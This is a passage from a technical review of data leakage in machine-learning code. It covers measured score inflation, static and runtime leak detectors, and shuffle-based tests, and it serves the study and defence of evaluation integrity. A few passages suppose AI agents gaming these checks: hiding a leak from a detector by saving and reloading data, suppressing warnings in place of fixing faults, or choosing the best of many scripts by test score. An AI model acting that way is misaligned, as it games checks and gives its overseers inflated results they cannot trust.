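The inflation also grows if each candidate is scored on its own random split, because some candidates then get luckier splits than others. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that scored themselves on changing splits reached their best results early and then got worse. When the researchers fixed the split, hid its labels and did the scoring themselves, the agents kept improving, and after 72 hours they ranked about 18 percentile points higher against human competitors. Because the researchers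 changed several things at once, the gain from the fixed split alone is unknown.

### When the average misleads

Roth's near-zero result applies to steps that ignore the labels, on tables with far more rows than columns. Feature selection usually depends on the labels. On 72 ordinary datasets, selecting features before the split raised AUC by only 0.001. On 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, the average increase was 0.018, and the increase reached 0.10 on some datasets with about as many features as rows. The random-data program that Yang and colleagues describe uses data with 50 features for every row.

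Brain imaging has similar proportions. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, predicted traits of young people from the connections between 268 brain regions, which gives 35,778 possible features per person. One of their four datasets had about 400 to 600 people. They measured performance by r, the correlation between predicted and actual values, and tested several leaks on that dataset:

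| Leak | Change in r: age | Reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting features before the split | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| Duplicating 20% of the people | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Removing the effect of known variables before the split | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

Without leakage, r was 0.80 for age, 0.30 for reasoning and 0.01 for attention problems. Leaky feature selection made the attention-problems model appear moderately good, though it had no predictive ability, and barely changed the strong model for age. Rosenblatt and colleagues mention a prominent article on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people that had the same fault. When other researchers removed the leak, its model had no predictive power. The article had collected 254 citations and has since been retracted.

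These results are consistent with Roth's. Rosenblatt and colleagues also found a harmless preprocessing leak. Correcting for differences between scanning sites using all the data changed r by at most 0.01. In both studies, the damage came from a step that used the labels, on data with many features. A detector that reports both kinds of step as preprocessing leakage hides this difference, although the code often shows whether a step receives the labels. Roth also found damage from target encoding, which replaces each category, such as a postcode, with the average label of its rows. Doing this before the split raised AUC by 0.021.

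Small datasets make most leaks worse. When Roth cut datasets down to 50 rows, adding copies of rare cases before the split raised AUC by 0.247, compared with 0.069 at 2,000 rows. Scaling before the split added only 0.005 even at 50 rows. Small samples also make the effect of a leak unpredictable. In one of Rosenblatt and colleagues' tests with 100 people, having members of the same family on both sides of the split changed r by anything from −0.34 to +0.25.

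Family leakage had almost no effect in larger samples, and even in a sample made up entirely of twins it raised r by only 0.02 to 0.04. But in Cang and Sun's brain-cell data, the same kind of mistake let a model predict even shuffled diagnoses. The effects probably differ because cells from one donor always share a diagnosis, whereas siblings can differ in age, reasoning and attention. Roth tested group leakage on only one dataset, where it added 0.01, so that figure can't be used to estimate the effect in medical data.

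The evidence on temporal leakage is also thin. Roth found 14 datasets with genuine dates. Ignoring the order of the rows raised AUC by an average of 0.023 across these datasets, but the effect was positive in only 57% of them. For credit-card fraud, the increase was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 on the full dataset.

Roth did not measure illegitimate features, and an average would mean little, because a column that restates the answer can make any model look perfect. Research on diagnosing autism from brain scans may include an example. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* reports that the best entries in a blind challenge reached an AUC of about 0.80, which fell to 0.72 on data from a new site. Studies that add questionnaire answers to the scans report accuracies of 95% to 100%. If the questionnaires ask about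 the behaviour doctors use to make the diagnosis, those models may be learning little from the scans.

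## How does static analysis find leakage without running the code?

A static analysis tool reads the code, traces which variables depend on which others, and checks whether anything derived from the test rows ends up in the training data. It doesn't need the dataset and usually finishes in seconds, so it could screen every program an agent writes. Yang and colleagues built a tool of this kind for notebooks.

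### Tracing the data

The tool first turns the program into a data-flow graph. Each variable is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the program uses the first to compute the second. Programs often reuse names, for instance by scaling a table called X and storing the result in X. The tool gives each version its own point, which keeps the scaled data separate from the original.

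Next, the tool labels the arrows by how each operation treats rows. Map operations, such as replacing missing values with a fixed number, are safe because they handle each row separately. Reduce operations, such as computing a column's average or selecting features, combine many rows, so their results can carry information from test rows into training rows. Operations that duplicate rows, such as oversampling, get a separate label because they can cause overlap leakage.

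The tool can't derive these labels from the program, because most of the operations are inside libraries. Yang and colleagues read the documentation of five libraries (scikit-learn, Keras, PyTorch, pandas and NumPy) and labelled the functions by hand. They treat functions that remove rows as harmless, which is not strictly true, because they expected warnings about such functions to be of little use.

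### Do two tables share rows?

The tool also has to determine whether two tables share rows. It can't read the rows, so it approximates the answer. It treats a table as related to anything computed from it. Two tables that come from the same original are harder to judge, because they could be the two parts of a correct split, which share no rows, or two rescaled copies, which share all of them.

By default, the tool assumes that such tables are the parts of a correct split and treats them as unrelated, with two exceptions. A table that a map operation produced from the original still has all the original rows, so it counts as related to everything else made from those rows. Tables also count as related if the program duplicated rows before making them.

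The default assumption can be wrong. Suppose a program uses the first 100 rows of a table for training and everything after the 50th row for testing. The two sets share 50 rows, but the tool treats them as unrelated. Yang and colleagues accepted this because they thought such mistakes were very rare and tracking individual rows would require running the program.

### Three detection rules

The tool then looks for calls to functions that train or evaluate a model, such as "fit" and "predict" in scikit-learn. It links each model to its training data and to all the data used to evaluate it before the program trains it again.

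Yang and colleagues note that even experts can't always tell from the code whether the programmer meant data for validation or for testing. Their tool therefore classifies data as validation data if the program evaluates models on the same or related data more than once, or inside a loop, and as test data if the program uses it for a single evaluation.

With this information, the tool applies three rules:

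- It reports preprocessing leakage if a model's training data depends on a reduce operation whose input is related to the model's evaluation data.
- It reports overlap leakage if a model's training data is related to all of its evaluation data. The word "all" matters because many programmers print a model's accuracy on the training rows next to its accuracy on the test rows, which is harmless.
- It reports multi-test leakage if the program evaluates models only on validation data, so that no model has a test set.

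### A worked example

Yang and colleagues illustrate the rules with a short program that contains all three leaks. It compares linear regression with ridge regression, a variant that penalises large coefficients. The program would fail as printed because it imports both models from the wrong part of scikit-learn, but a reader can still trace the data through it.

| Step | What the program does |
|---|---|
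| 1 | Loads a table, X_0, and the labels |
| 2 | Fits a feature selector on X_0 (a reduce operation) |
| 3 | Applies the selector to X_0, which gives X, a table with half the columns (a map operation) |
| 4 | Splits X into X_train and X_test |
| 5 | Fits the linear regression on X_train and scores it on X_test |
| 6 | Fits the ridge regression on X and scores it on X_test |
| 7 | Keeps the model with the higher score |

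The preprocessing rule applies to the linear regression. Its training data, X_train, comes from X, which depends on the selector. The selector comes from a reduce operation on X_0, and X_test also derives from X_0. The test rows therefore influenced which columns the model was trained on.

The overlap rule applies to the ridge regression because the program trains it on X and evaluates it only on X_test, which is part of X. The linear regression passes this rule because X_train and X_test are the two parts of a split.

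Steps 5 and 6 both score a model on X_test, so the tool classifies X_test as validation data. The program contains no other evaluation, so neither model has a test set, and the tool reports multi-test leakage.

The corrected program splits X_0 first, fits the selector on the training part alone, and then applies it to both parts. The input of the reduce operation is now unrelated to X_test, which removes the preprocessing leak. Training both models on the training part removes the overlap. The program then scores the winning model once on a new table, X_test_new. X_test still counts as validation data, but the program now also has a test set, so the multi-test warning disappears. A programmer can make the first two corrections by rearranging the code, but the third requires rows that the program hasn't used yet.

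### How much does it miss?

Yang and colleagues tested the tool on hand-labelled notebooks drawn at random from GitHub. It could analyse 94 of the 100 notebooks, because the other six had syntax errors. It found 40 of the 59 leaks, a recall of 68%, and raised one false alarm.

Recall was lowest for multi-test leakage. Across all 100 notebooks, the tool found 19 of the 32 hand-labeled cases of multi-test leakage (about 60%), 15 of the 20 cases of preprocessing leakage and 7 of the 8 cases of overlap leakage.

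The 19 misses had several causes:

| Cause | Missed leaks |
|---|---|
| The notebook used a library the tool does not support | 6 |
| The tool mistook a single test case for a test set | 3 |
| The notebook saved a model to storage or loaded one | 3 |
| The tool did not recognise an evaluation | 3 |
| Type inference was inaccurate | 2 |
| The tool misjudged whether tables were related | 2 |

Type inference works out what kind of object a variable holds. The tool needs this information because different libraries use the same function names.

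Yang and colleagues also report an accuracy of 92.9% (262 of 282 items classified correctly), a figure that later papers repeat. The accuracy is much higher than the recall because 223 of the 282 items had no leakage. A tool that never flagged anything would have been 79% accurate.

Even the recall may be too high. One author labelled the notebooks and consulted a second only where the labels and the tool disagreed, which led them to correct the labels of seven notebooks. A leak that both the first author and the tool missed would not have been counted. The sample is also small, at 59 faults, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 55% to 78%.

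The analysis took 3.23 seconds per notebook on average, and type inference accounted for two thirds of that time.

### A survey of public notebooks

Yang and colleagues then ran the tool on a much larger collection. They gathered every notebook from GitHub repositories created in September 2021 and kept the 107,603 that used a machine-learning library the tool supports. They added notebooks from two popular Kaggle competitions, one on Titanic survivors and one on house prices. The table gives the percentage of notebooks with at least one flag.

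| Notebooks | Number | Preprocessing | Overlap | Multi-test | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, all | 107,603 | 12.3 | 6.5 | 18.5 | 29.6 |
| GitHub, popular | 920 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 15.9 | 20.9 |
| GitHub, tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| GitHub, assignments | 7,576 | 13.9 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 33.0 |
| Kaggle, most votes | 312 | 56.1 | – | – | – |
| Kaggle, most recent | 358 | 55.8 | – | – | – |

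The true leakage rate among GitHub notebooks is probably higher than 29.6%, because the tool misses about a third of the leaks. In the hand-labelled sample, 40 of the 100 notebooks had at least one leak. About a third of the notebooks in the survey don't train a model, so the rate among those that do is even higher.

There are no figures for overlap and multi-test leakage in the Kaggle notebooks, because contestants don't receive the test labels. Preprocessing leakage is more than four times as common in Kaggle notebooks as in GitHub notebooks in general, and it is just as common in the Kaggle notebooks with the most votes. Ovcharenko and colleagues suspect that agents learned from Kaggle code to join training and test tables. The Kaggle results are consistent with this, but they only show that the habit is common there.

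Many of these leaks probably did little harm. The most common sources of preprocessing leakage were scaling, computing averages and standard deviations, and principal component analysis (which condenses many columns into a few). Scaling before the split has almost no effect on most datasets. When Yang and colleagues corrected some of the notebooks, the accuracy often changed little or not at all, so the survey is better evidence of bad coding habits than of wrong results.

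The survey also suggests that people overlook these errors because the relevant lines of code are far apart. The reduce operation and the place where the program uses the leaky training data were 293 lines apart on average. In notebooks flagged for multi-test leakage, two evaluations on the same data were 255 lines apart on average.

### Can a tool prove that there is no leak?

The rules of Yang and colleagues can miss leakage because they rely on approximations, such as the assumption that splits are correct. In *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning* (2025), Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković set out to prove that a program has no leakage between training and test data. They built their analysis into NBLyzer, a program that checks notebooks. Subotić, Bojanić and Stojić had sketched an earlier version in *Statically Detecting Data Leakages in Data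 Science Code* (2022), but Urban and colleagues found errors in its logic.

Abstract interpretation follows a program using descriptions of the data instead of the data itself. Each description covers every table that could occur at that point in the program. For each table, NBLyzer records the file it came from, its columns, a range of row numbers, and a taint flag, which marks data that has been through an operation that combines information from different rows, such as scaling. Where the program trains and tests a model, NBLyzer checks whether the training and test tables come from the same file. If they do, it raises an alarm when their row ranges and columns overlap or when the data is tainted.

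NBLyzer tracks row ranges, so it can catch some faulty splits that the other tool would miss. In one notebook, the training set ran up to and including the row where the test set began, so both sets contained that row. A single shared row would rarely change a score noticeably, though.

Urban and colleagues define a program as free of leakage if changing a row of the input file can change the training data or the test data, but never both. Their example is a table with one column and four rows, containing 3, 9, 9 and 9. The program rescales the column so that the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, then uses the first two rows for training and the last two for testing. The training values are 0 and 1, and the test values are 1 and 1. If the first row changes from 3 to 9, all four values are equal and the program turns them all into 0. Changing one training row has altered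 both the training data and the test data, so the program has leakage.

If the program splits the table first and rescales each half separately, the same change affects only the training half. The test half contains two nines before and after the change, and rescaling turns them into two zeros in both cases.

This definition is too strict because it also forbids information from passing from the training rows to the test set, which good practice requires. A programmer should compute the scaling from the training rows and apply it to both sets, so that a given value means the same thing in each. Changing a training row can then alter both sets, which violates the definition. The corrected program in the worked example also violates it, since the training rows determine which columns the test set keeps. The rules of Yang and colleagues check only for information that passes from evaluation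 data into training data, the direction that causes leakage.

The proof works because the descriptions include all the data a program might use, and sometimes more. If a program selects rows 1 and 100, for instance, NBLyzer records the range from 1 to 100. It may therefore raise false alarms, but a program that passes should be free of leaks. Urban and colleagues proved this for a small made-up language whose five kinds of statement read files, select rows and columns, merge tables, transform them, and train or test models.

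Passing the check is weaker evidence for real Python programs. NBLyzer doesn't handle code that the program generates as it runs, or two names for the same table, though these were rare in the notebooks tested. It also relies on a list of functions that mix rows and assumes all others are harmless, so a scaling function missing from the list can hide a leak. In the trial, it followed sequences of at most five cells (a notebook's blocks of code), so it would miss a leak that needs six cells to appear. The average notebook had about 24. The proof also doesn't cover illegitimate features or group leakage, which Urban and colleagues leave for future work.

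NBLyzer was tested on 2,413 notebooks from four Kaggle competitions and could process 2,111 of them. Because users can run a notebook's cells in any order, it examined 7,378 possible sequences. It raised 27 alarms, and four data scientists at Microsoft judged 25 of them correct, a precision of 93%. Ten of the correct alarms were due to tainted data in five notebooks, and 15 were due to overlapping rows in 11 notebooks. More than 99% of the analyses took less than a second per notebook.

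Both false alarms involved "fit_transform", a function name that scikit-learn uses for scaling and for converting category names into numbers. NBLyzer doesn't track what kind of object a variable holds, so it treats both uses as mixing rows.

Urban and colleagues didn't measure recall, but there is reason to think it was low. NBLyzer found tainted data in 5 of 2,111 Kaggle notebooks (0.2%), whereas the other tool reported preprocessing leakage in 56% of its Kaggle notebooks. Differences between the competitions may explain part of the gap, but NBLyzer's five-cell limit and list of functions probably also contributed. Running both tools on the same hand-labelled notebooks would show how much leakage each one misses.

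### Warnings in the editor

Two later projects make the tool by Yang and colleagues easier to use. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) is an extension for the code editor PyCharm that runs the original analysis on the open file, highlights the leaks and offers a "quick fix" for each. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does the same for notebooks in the editor Visual Studio Code and lets users ask a language model for a correction.

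Neither project measured how accurately its extension detects leaks. Both reuse the earlier accuracy figures and report trials on 31 files from the same labelled collection, with eight participants for the first version and three for the second. The second version also reads the tool's output differently because, according to Truong and colleagues, the files the first version read didn't show which training and test steps belonged together, which could lead to misinterpretation.

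The quick fixes are less reliable than the warnings. For preprocessing leakage, the first version moves the split above the faulty step and adds a note asking the programmer to check the code. For multi-test leakage, it gives the test data a different name at each evaluation and adds a note asking the programmer to load new data. AlOmar and colleagues suggest that users with this problem had probably just made naming mistakes, but renaming the test data leaves the same rows in use.

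The second version adds a final evaluation, with a placeholder for new test rows that the programmer has to supply. In the published example, the added code applies the feature selector to these rows but then scores the model on the data without feature selection. That data has twice as many columns as the model expects, so the program would fail.

### Does this work on agents' code?

Nobody appears to have measured how well static leakage detectors work on programs written by agents. The studies described here tested them on code from GitHub and Kaggle, and the main trials took place before agents wrote much of that code. According to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, only some agent systems check their programs for leakage between training and test data. *MLE-STAR* checks with a language model that is given only the block of code that prepares the data.

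The existing tools should work best when an agent writes a single script with common libraries, and they have more trouble with larger projects. Yang and colleagues often found training and test tables joined in Kaggle notebooks, and their tool detected the leak. Ovcharenko and colleagues found the same fault in agents' programs.

An agent may put scaling in one file, the split in a second and training in a third, so each file looks harmless by itself. *Beyond Local Patterns* (Mahmoudi, Moha and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecDetect4ML, a tool that follows function calls across files. It looks for 22 patterns that often indicate problems in machine-learning code, including preprocessing before the split. Six annotators inspected ten GitHub projects and found 94 cases in which the evidence was spread over several files. The tool found 81 of them, compared with 17 when it examined only the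 syntax of each file.

This shows that following data across files is feasible, but it provides little evidence about detecting leakage, because only four of the 2,547 cases in the benchmark were data leakage. SpecDetect4ML found three of them and raised six false alarms. Four cases are too few for a useful estimate of its recall, and the false alarms suggest that its precision is low.

Settings stored outside the code are another obstacle. In Mahmoudi and colleagues' example, the program scales the data only if a setting enables it, so the code alone doesn't show whether the leak occurs. Their tool found 44 of the 132 cases that depended on settings and none of the 110 that became visible only when the program ran.

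**Unlisted libraries.** Unsupported libraries were the most common cause of missed leaks in the trial by Yang and colleagues, even though every notebook used at least one supported library. Agents can use any public library or write their own functions, so the problem may be worse in their code. Someone also has to keep the lists of supported libraries up to date. Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, reviewed similar checkers for machine-learning code and found that one had stopped working after a dependency was updated, and that the developer of another had abandoned it after graduating. Samsonau's own checker uses a language model, but he considers fixed rules more reliable for the patterns they can express.

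An agent may write one script that prepares and saves the data, and another that loads the file and trains a model. The second script contains no record of how the first one produced the file. Urban and colleagues describe an extension that recognises when a program reads the same file twice, but their formal language has no statement for saving a file. Recording each row's origin at run time could close this gap.

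Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer can trick their tool into missing a leak by saving data to a file and loading it again. An agent told to remove all warnings might do the same instead of fixing the leak, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.

Generated data causes a similar problem. The AI Scientist v2 generated arithmetic expressions that overlapped between its training and test sets. The two sets didn't come from a common table that a tool could trace them back to, so rules about shared rows would probably have missed the overlap.

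Multi-test leakage is likely to be the hardest of the three types to detect in agents' work. Suppose an agent writes 50 scripts, each of which trains one model and scores it once on the test set. The tool finds a single evaluation in each script, so it classifies the data as test data and reports no leak. The leak occurs when the agent picks the script with the best score. In the systems that Luo and colleagues studied, this choice happened outside the experiment's code.

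The tool is also likely to raise false alarms. On many benchmarks, the organisers keep the test set and score the agent's final program themselves. An agent can then legitimately compare two models on its own validation data, but the tool reports multi-test leakage because the code contains no final test. Yang and colleagues mention such false alarms and consider them tolerable because a programmer can ignore them. False alarms would do more harm in a system that automatically rejects flagged programs.

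Both errors arise because the tool has to guess which data is the test set. In an agent system, whoever sets the task usually knows this and could tell the tool. The software that runs the agent could then count every evaluation on the test set across all scripts, including scripts the agent later deleted.

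## What can be caught by running the code and tracking its data?

A checker that runs the program can identify which rows end up in the training and test sets, rather than relying on the split being correct. It can also change the data and record the effect. Yang and colleagues avoided running code because it would have slowed their tool down, but an agent has to run its program anyway to get a score.

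### Numbering the rows

Row provenance records which source rows each row in the program's data came from. The checker numbers the source rows, keeps the numbers attached as the program filters, joins and splits the data, and then looks for numbers that appear in both the training and test sets.

The tool by Yang and colleagues accepts the faulty split `a, b = o[:100], o[50:]` as clean. If the table has 200 rows, the training set contains rows 1 to 100 and the test set contains rows 51 to 200, so rows 51 to 100, a third of the test set, are in both. A model that memorises its training rows and gets 70% of new rows right would score 80% on this test set (50 + 70 correct out of 150).

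*Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* (Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2021) presents mlinspect, a Python library that can track rows in this way without changes to the program. Its main purpose is to show how data preparation changes the share of each demographic group. The library intercepts calls to pandas and scikit-learn. When a step drops, joins or splits rows, mlinspect adds a column of row numbers to the table and removes it immediately afterwards, so the numbers never become features.

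A joined row has several source rows, one from each table. ArgusEyes, a screening system built on mlinspect, stores these sources with the final training and test data. *Screening Native ML Pipelines with "ArgusEyes"* (Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a row in one set comes from row 5 of the first table and row 7 of the second, while a row in the other set comes from row 4 of the first table and row 7 of the second. A search for identical combinations of source rows would miss this overlap. The overlap is harmless if the second table lists shops, but it may be group leakage if the table lists patients.

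Tracking with mlinspect adds a moderate amount of running time, which grew in proportion to the number of rows in tests with up to a million rows. A single step can slow down a lot because the tracking runs in Python while the libraries use faster compiled code, but training usually takes much longer than data preparation. These tests recorded origins for only a sample of the rows, whereas an overlap check needs the origin of every row.

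Row numbers alone don't reveal preprocessing leakage, because a scaled training row keeps its number even if the scaler computed its average from the test rows too. Grafberger and colleagues point out that one can find this fault by checking mlinspect's record of the processing steps, which is similar to what a static tool does.

Data tracking also misses some overlaps between training and test data. When a program removes duplicates, mlinspect saves time by recording only one possible source for each remaining row. If rows 12 and 80 are identical and the training set keeps one copy, recorded as row 12, the overlap with a test set that contains row 80 goes undetected. mlinspect also assigns new row numbers whenever a program loads a file, so it can't trace rows that one script saves and another loads. In *ARGUSEYES*, Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2021) leave checks across several runs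 for future work and acknowledge that their system needs programs written largely with standard pandas and scikit-learn operations, which may often not be the case.

There is little evidence on how much these tools catch. *Proactively Screening Machine Learning Pipelines with ArgusEyes* (2023) shows its tool detecting a leak in a program that predicts prices. In *Automated Provenance-Based Screening of ML Data Preparation Pipelines* (2024), Schelter, Guha and Grafberger evaluate their system on several example programs with real data. A few examples can show that the method works, but they are not enough to estimate its recall.

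### Comparing the rows themselves

A checker can also compare the contents of the training and test sets, which requires no record of where the rows came from. This would have caught the overlap between the training and test sets of arithmetic expressions that The AI Scientist v2 generated. To find exact copies, the checker computes a short fingerprint of each training row and looks for the fingerprint of each test row among them, so it reads the data only once.

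Equal rows aren't always copies, though. Suppose a table has ten yes-or-no columns and all 1,024 possible rows are equally likely. With 1,000 training rows, the chance that a new test row matches at least one is 1 − (1,023/1,024)^1,000, or 62%. A check for exact matches would therefore flag most test rows even if every row described a different person. Exact matches are much stronger evidence of copying in tables with many columns of precise measurements.

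Exact comparison also misses altered copies. *Data Leakage*, a page in the documentation of the data-checking tool DataEval, mentions cropped, rescaled, recompressed or rotated images. To find these, a checker needs a similarity measure and a threshold above which it reports a pair.

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a paper on a leakage-checking package for the programming language R, used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.995 to detect near-duplicate rows. Cosine similarity is 1 when two rows have values in the same proportions. Two patients with activity levels of (10, 8, 5) and (11, 8, 5) for three genes have a similarity of 0.999, so they would count as near-duplicates although one value differs by 10%. Unrelated patients can also pass the threshold if the same genes are highly active in most patients.

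This may have happened in Korkmaz's case study, which used 2,015 samples from 14 studies of ovarian cancer. When the program held out one study at a time, the check reported 21,435 near-duplicate pairs with one sample in training and the other in the test set. That is an average of 21 near-duplicates per sample, all from other studies. Korkmaz suggests they are probably repeated measurements or patients who appear in several studies, but 21 per sample is too many for that to explain most of them. The threshold was probably too loose, and Korkmaz warns that the count depends on it.

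Comparing every pair is also slow for large datasets. The 2,015 samples form about two million pairs, while a million rows would form 500 billion, so a checker would need a faster, approximate search.

Entities shared between the training and test sets are easier to find if the data includes an identifier, such as a patient number. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 short brain recordings from 30 people. If a program randomly assigns a fifth of the recordings to the test set, no recording is in both sets, but nearly all 30 people are, because each person has 20 recordings. Comparing person numbers across the two sets reveals this problem, provided someone has specified that the reported result is meant to apply to new people.

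Identifiers can be wrong, as with the 18 DermaMNIST pairs that showed the same lesion under two numbers. A checker can also flag a correct design if it treats a strong association between the train/test split and the studies as suspicious. Korkmaz's package measures this association on a scale from 0 to 1. The correct design, which held out whole studies, scored 1.000, and the leaky one scored 0.079.

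An agent might suppress such warnings instead of fixing the fault. The small open-source checker targetleak, which looks for shared rows and entities, lets users mark a column as reviewed but still lists it in the report. That rule seems sensible for agents too.

Multi-test leakage leaves no trace in the rows, so comparing them can't reveal it.

### Changing the test rows and running again

The two-run test checks directly for non-interference, the requirement that training not depend on the test data. The checker runs the program, changes only the test rows in the source data, runs the program again with the same random seed, and compares the outputs that should not depend on those rows. These outputs include the prepared training data, the parameters of each preprocessing step, and the trained model.

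Suppose a column contains 2, 4 and 6 in the training rows and 8 and 10 in the test rows, and the program subtracts an average from every value. The checker runs the program once on this data, then changes the 10 to 110 and runs it again.

| Average computed from | Run | Average | Training values | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | Original | 6 | −4, −2, 0 | 2, 4 |
| All rows | Changed | 26 | −24, −22, −20 | −18, 84 |
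| Training rows | Original | 4 | −2, 0, 2 | 4, 6 |
| Training rows | Changed | 4 | −2, 0, 2 | 4, 106 |

In the leaky version, the training values change although the checker altered only a test row. In the correct version, they stay the same.

If the program has no other source of variation, a difference in the training data proves that the training data depends on the test rows, but not that the score is wrong. For example, ordinary linear regression would change its constant term to offset the different average, leaving its predictions for the unchanged rows the same. Also comparing those predictions would help separate harmful leaks from harmless ones.

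The test can find faults that static tools ignore. Yang and colleagues treat removing rows as harmless, but a program may remove rows with unusually high values using a limit computed from all the data. Changing a test value can then change which training rows remain.

Changing the test labels can also reveal multi-test leakage if the program itself chooses the winning model, because the program may then keep a different one. Luo and colleagues used the same idea when they reversed the test scores of candidate experiments.

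When a test fails, someone may still have to judge whether the code is wrong. The example program in the mlinspect paper labels patients as high-risk if they have more than 1.2 times the average number of complications for their age group, and it computes that average before the train/test split. If the average is 5, the limit is 6, and a training patient with 7 complications is labeled high-risk. If changing the test rows raises the average to 6, the limit becomes 7.2 and the same patient is no longer high-risk. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the label is supposed to compare patients with everyone in the dataset.

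A passed test covers only the changes the checker tried. If the program above subtracted the median of all rows instead of the average, changing 10 to 110 would have no effect, because the median of the five values would still be 6. Changing 10 to 0 would reveal the leak, because the median would drop to 4. A checker should therefore try several changes, including very high and very low values, missing values and different labels. Even then, it can miss a leak in code that runs only under other settings.

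Randomness causes false alarms. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide to reusing published models, cites an earlier study in which accuracy varied by up to 2.9% between training runs with the same seed. The checker should first run the unchanged program twice to see how much its results vary. Even if the two runs produce different models, their prepared training data may be identical, which makes it easier to compare.

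Even with a fixed seed, the training data can change between runs when no useful information has leaked. If a program fills each gap with a random number, an extra gap in the test rows uses up one number and shifts all the later ones, which may change the training data. Similarly, a program that balances the labels between the training and test sets may split the data differently when the test labels change. The checker can avoid this by saving the split from the first run and reusing it, but then it no longer tests the splitting step.

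A checker that compares only the prepared data has to repeat the preparation but not the training. *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (Grafberger, 2024) proposes reusing intermediate results when several versions of a program share most of their steps. *mlidea* (Grafberger, Groth and Schelter, 2025) presents a library that runs hidden variants of a program while a person is writing it, to look for problems. Such a library could also perform two-run tests. These tests also apply to temporal leakage if the checker changes future rows instead of test rows.

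No study appears to have measured how many leaks the general two-run test finds in real programs.

### Shuffling the labels

For this test, the checker randomly reassigns the labels in the raw data, leaves everything else unchanged, and reruns the whole program. The features no longer have any real connection with the labels, so the AUC should be about 0.5. A clearly higher score means the program has carried information about the test labels into training. Accuracy is less suitable because a model that always predicts the most common label can still score well.

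The random-data program with 10,000 features shows why this works. Its labels are already unrelated to the features, so shuffling them changes nothing important, and the program would again score well above 0.5.

The test catches some leaks and misses others:

| Fault | What happens after shuffling | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting features by label before the split | The chosen columns match the shuffled labels in the test rows | Yes |
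| Oversampling before the split | Artificial rows carry shuffled labels into both sets | Yes |
| Splitting the data with shared rows | Each shared row has the same label in both sets | Yes |
| Scaling before the split | The scaler doesn't use the labels | No |
| Using an illegitimate feature from the source data | The column matches the old labels but not the shuffled ones | No |
| Leaving duplicates in the source data | The copies receive labels independently of each other | No |

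With the split that shares 50 of 150 test rows with the training set, a model that memorises its training rows would get those 50 right and guess the other 100, for an accuracy of about 67%. Vandewiele and colleagues' experiment on pure noise suggests what to expect from oversampling, since only the leaky order gave a score above chance.

An illegitimate feature passes the label-shuffling test because shuffling breaks the connection to the labels that made the feature useful. For example, a stored column that records how many tests failed in a software build no longer predicts which builds are labeled "failed" after shuffling. The test catches a column that the program computes from the labels while it runs, as in target encoding, because the program recomputes the column from the shuffled labels and the leak remains.

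Whether shuffling labels exposes group leakage depends on how the checker shuffles them. If every brain cell receives its own random label, recognising the donor doesn't help the model, so the test misses the leak. Cang and Sun exposed the leak by shuffling the diagnoses among donors instead, so that all of a donor's cells still shared a label.

### How much to rerun

The test can reveal a leak only in steps that the program repeats with the shuffled labels. Baygin and colleagues recommend repeating the entire analysis, including preprocessing and feature selection. *PRAISE* describes a narrower version that shuffles only the training labels and retrains the model. This version would miss the fault in the random-data program. The columns would already have been chosen with the original labels, and a model trained on shuffled labels would learn nothing useful from those columns.

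*Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) reports a more thorough test, which repeated the model tuning and training after each of 200 shuffles. The feature table stayed fixed, so the test couldn't detect leakage in the steps that produced it. A program may also use the labels to split the data, so that they are balanced across the parts. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) argues that such a program has to split the data again after each shuffle. It also cautions that passing the test does not prove there is no leakage.

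If an agent chose the best of 50 programs by test score, a checker could not measure the effect of that selection by rerunning only the winner. The checker would have to repeat the agent's whole search with shuffled labels. Even then, the effect may be small. On 10,000 test rows, the best of 20 models that guess independently scores only about 51%, compared with the 50% expected from a single guessing model.

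The number of reruns needed depends partly on the size of the test set. When two labels are equally common, the accuracy of random guesses on 50 test rows has a standard deviation of seven percentage points, so a single result of 60% is weak evidence of a fault. On 10,000 rows, the standard deviation is half a point, and a single result of 60% would be strong evidence.

Researchers often use shuffling instead to test whether the real score is better than chance. They calculate a p-value by adding one to the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, then dividing by the number of shuffles plus one. With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/201, or 0.005; with 23, it is 0.042. A low p-value doesn't rule out leakage. If the real AUC is 0.90 and the shuffled runs average 0.75, the p-value may be very low, but the 0.75 shows that something is wrong.

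### Measured detection rates

Korkmaz measured how a related test performs on simulated data. The features were unrelated to the outcome, as they would be after label shuffling, and Korkmaz then added one leaky column to each dataset. The program trained a model once and compared its predictions with 200 random rearrangements of the labels. The table shows how often the result was significant at the 5% level.

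| Added column | 100 rows | 250 rows | 500 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| Average outcome of each person | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average outcome of each batch | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Outcome with a little noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Later value of a biomarker | 9% | 9% | 9% | 6% |

The test found the three columns computed from the outcome but missed the later biomarker value, which contains no information about the outcome when there is no real signal. The high rates also reflect how strong the leaks were. The noisy copy of the outcome produced an AUC of 0.99 by itself, and the two averages produced about 0.72. Subtler leaks would be harder to detect. Korkmaz didn't simulate ordinary preprocessing leakage.

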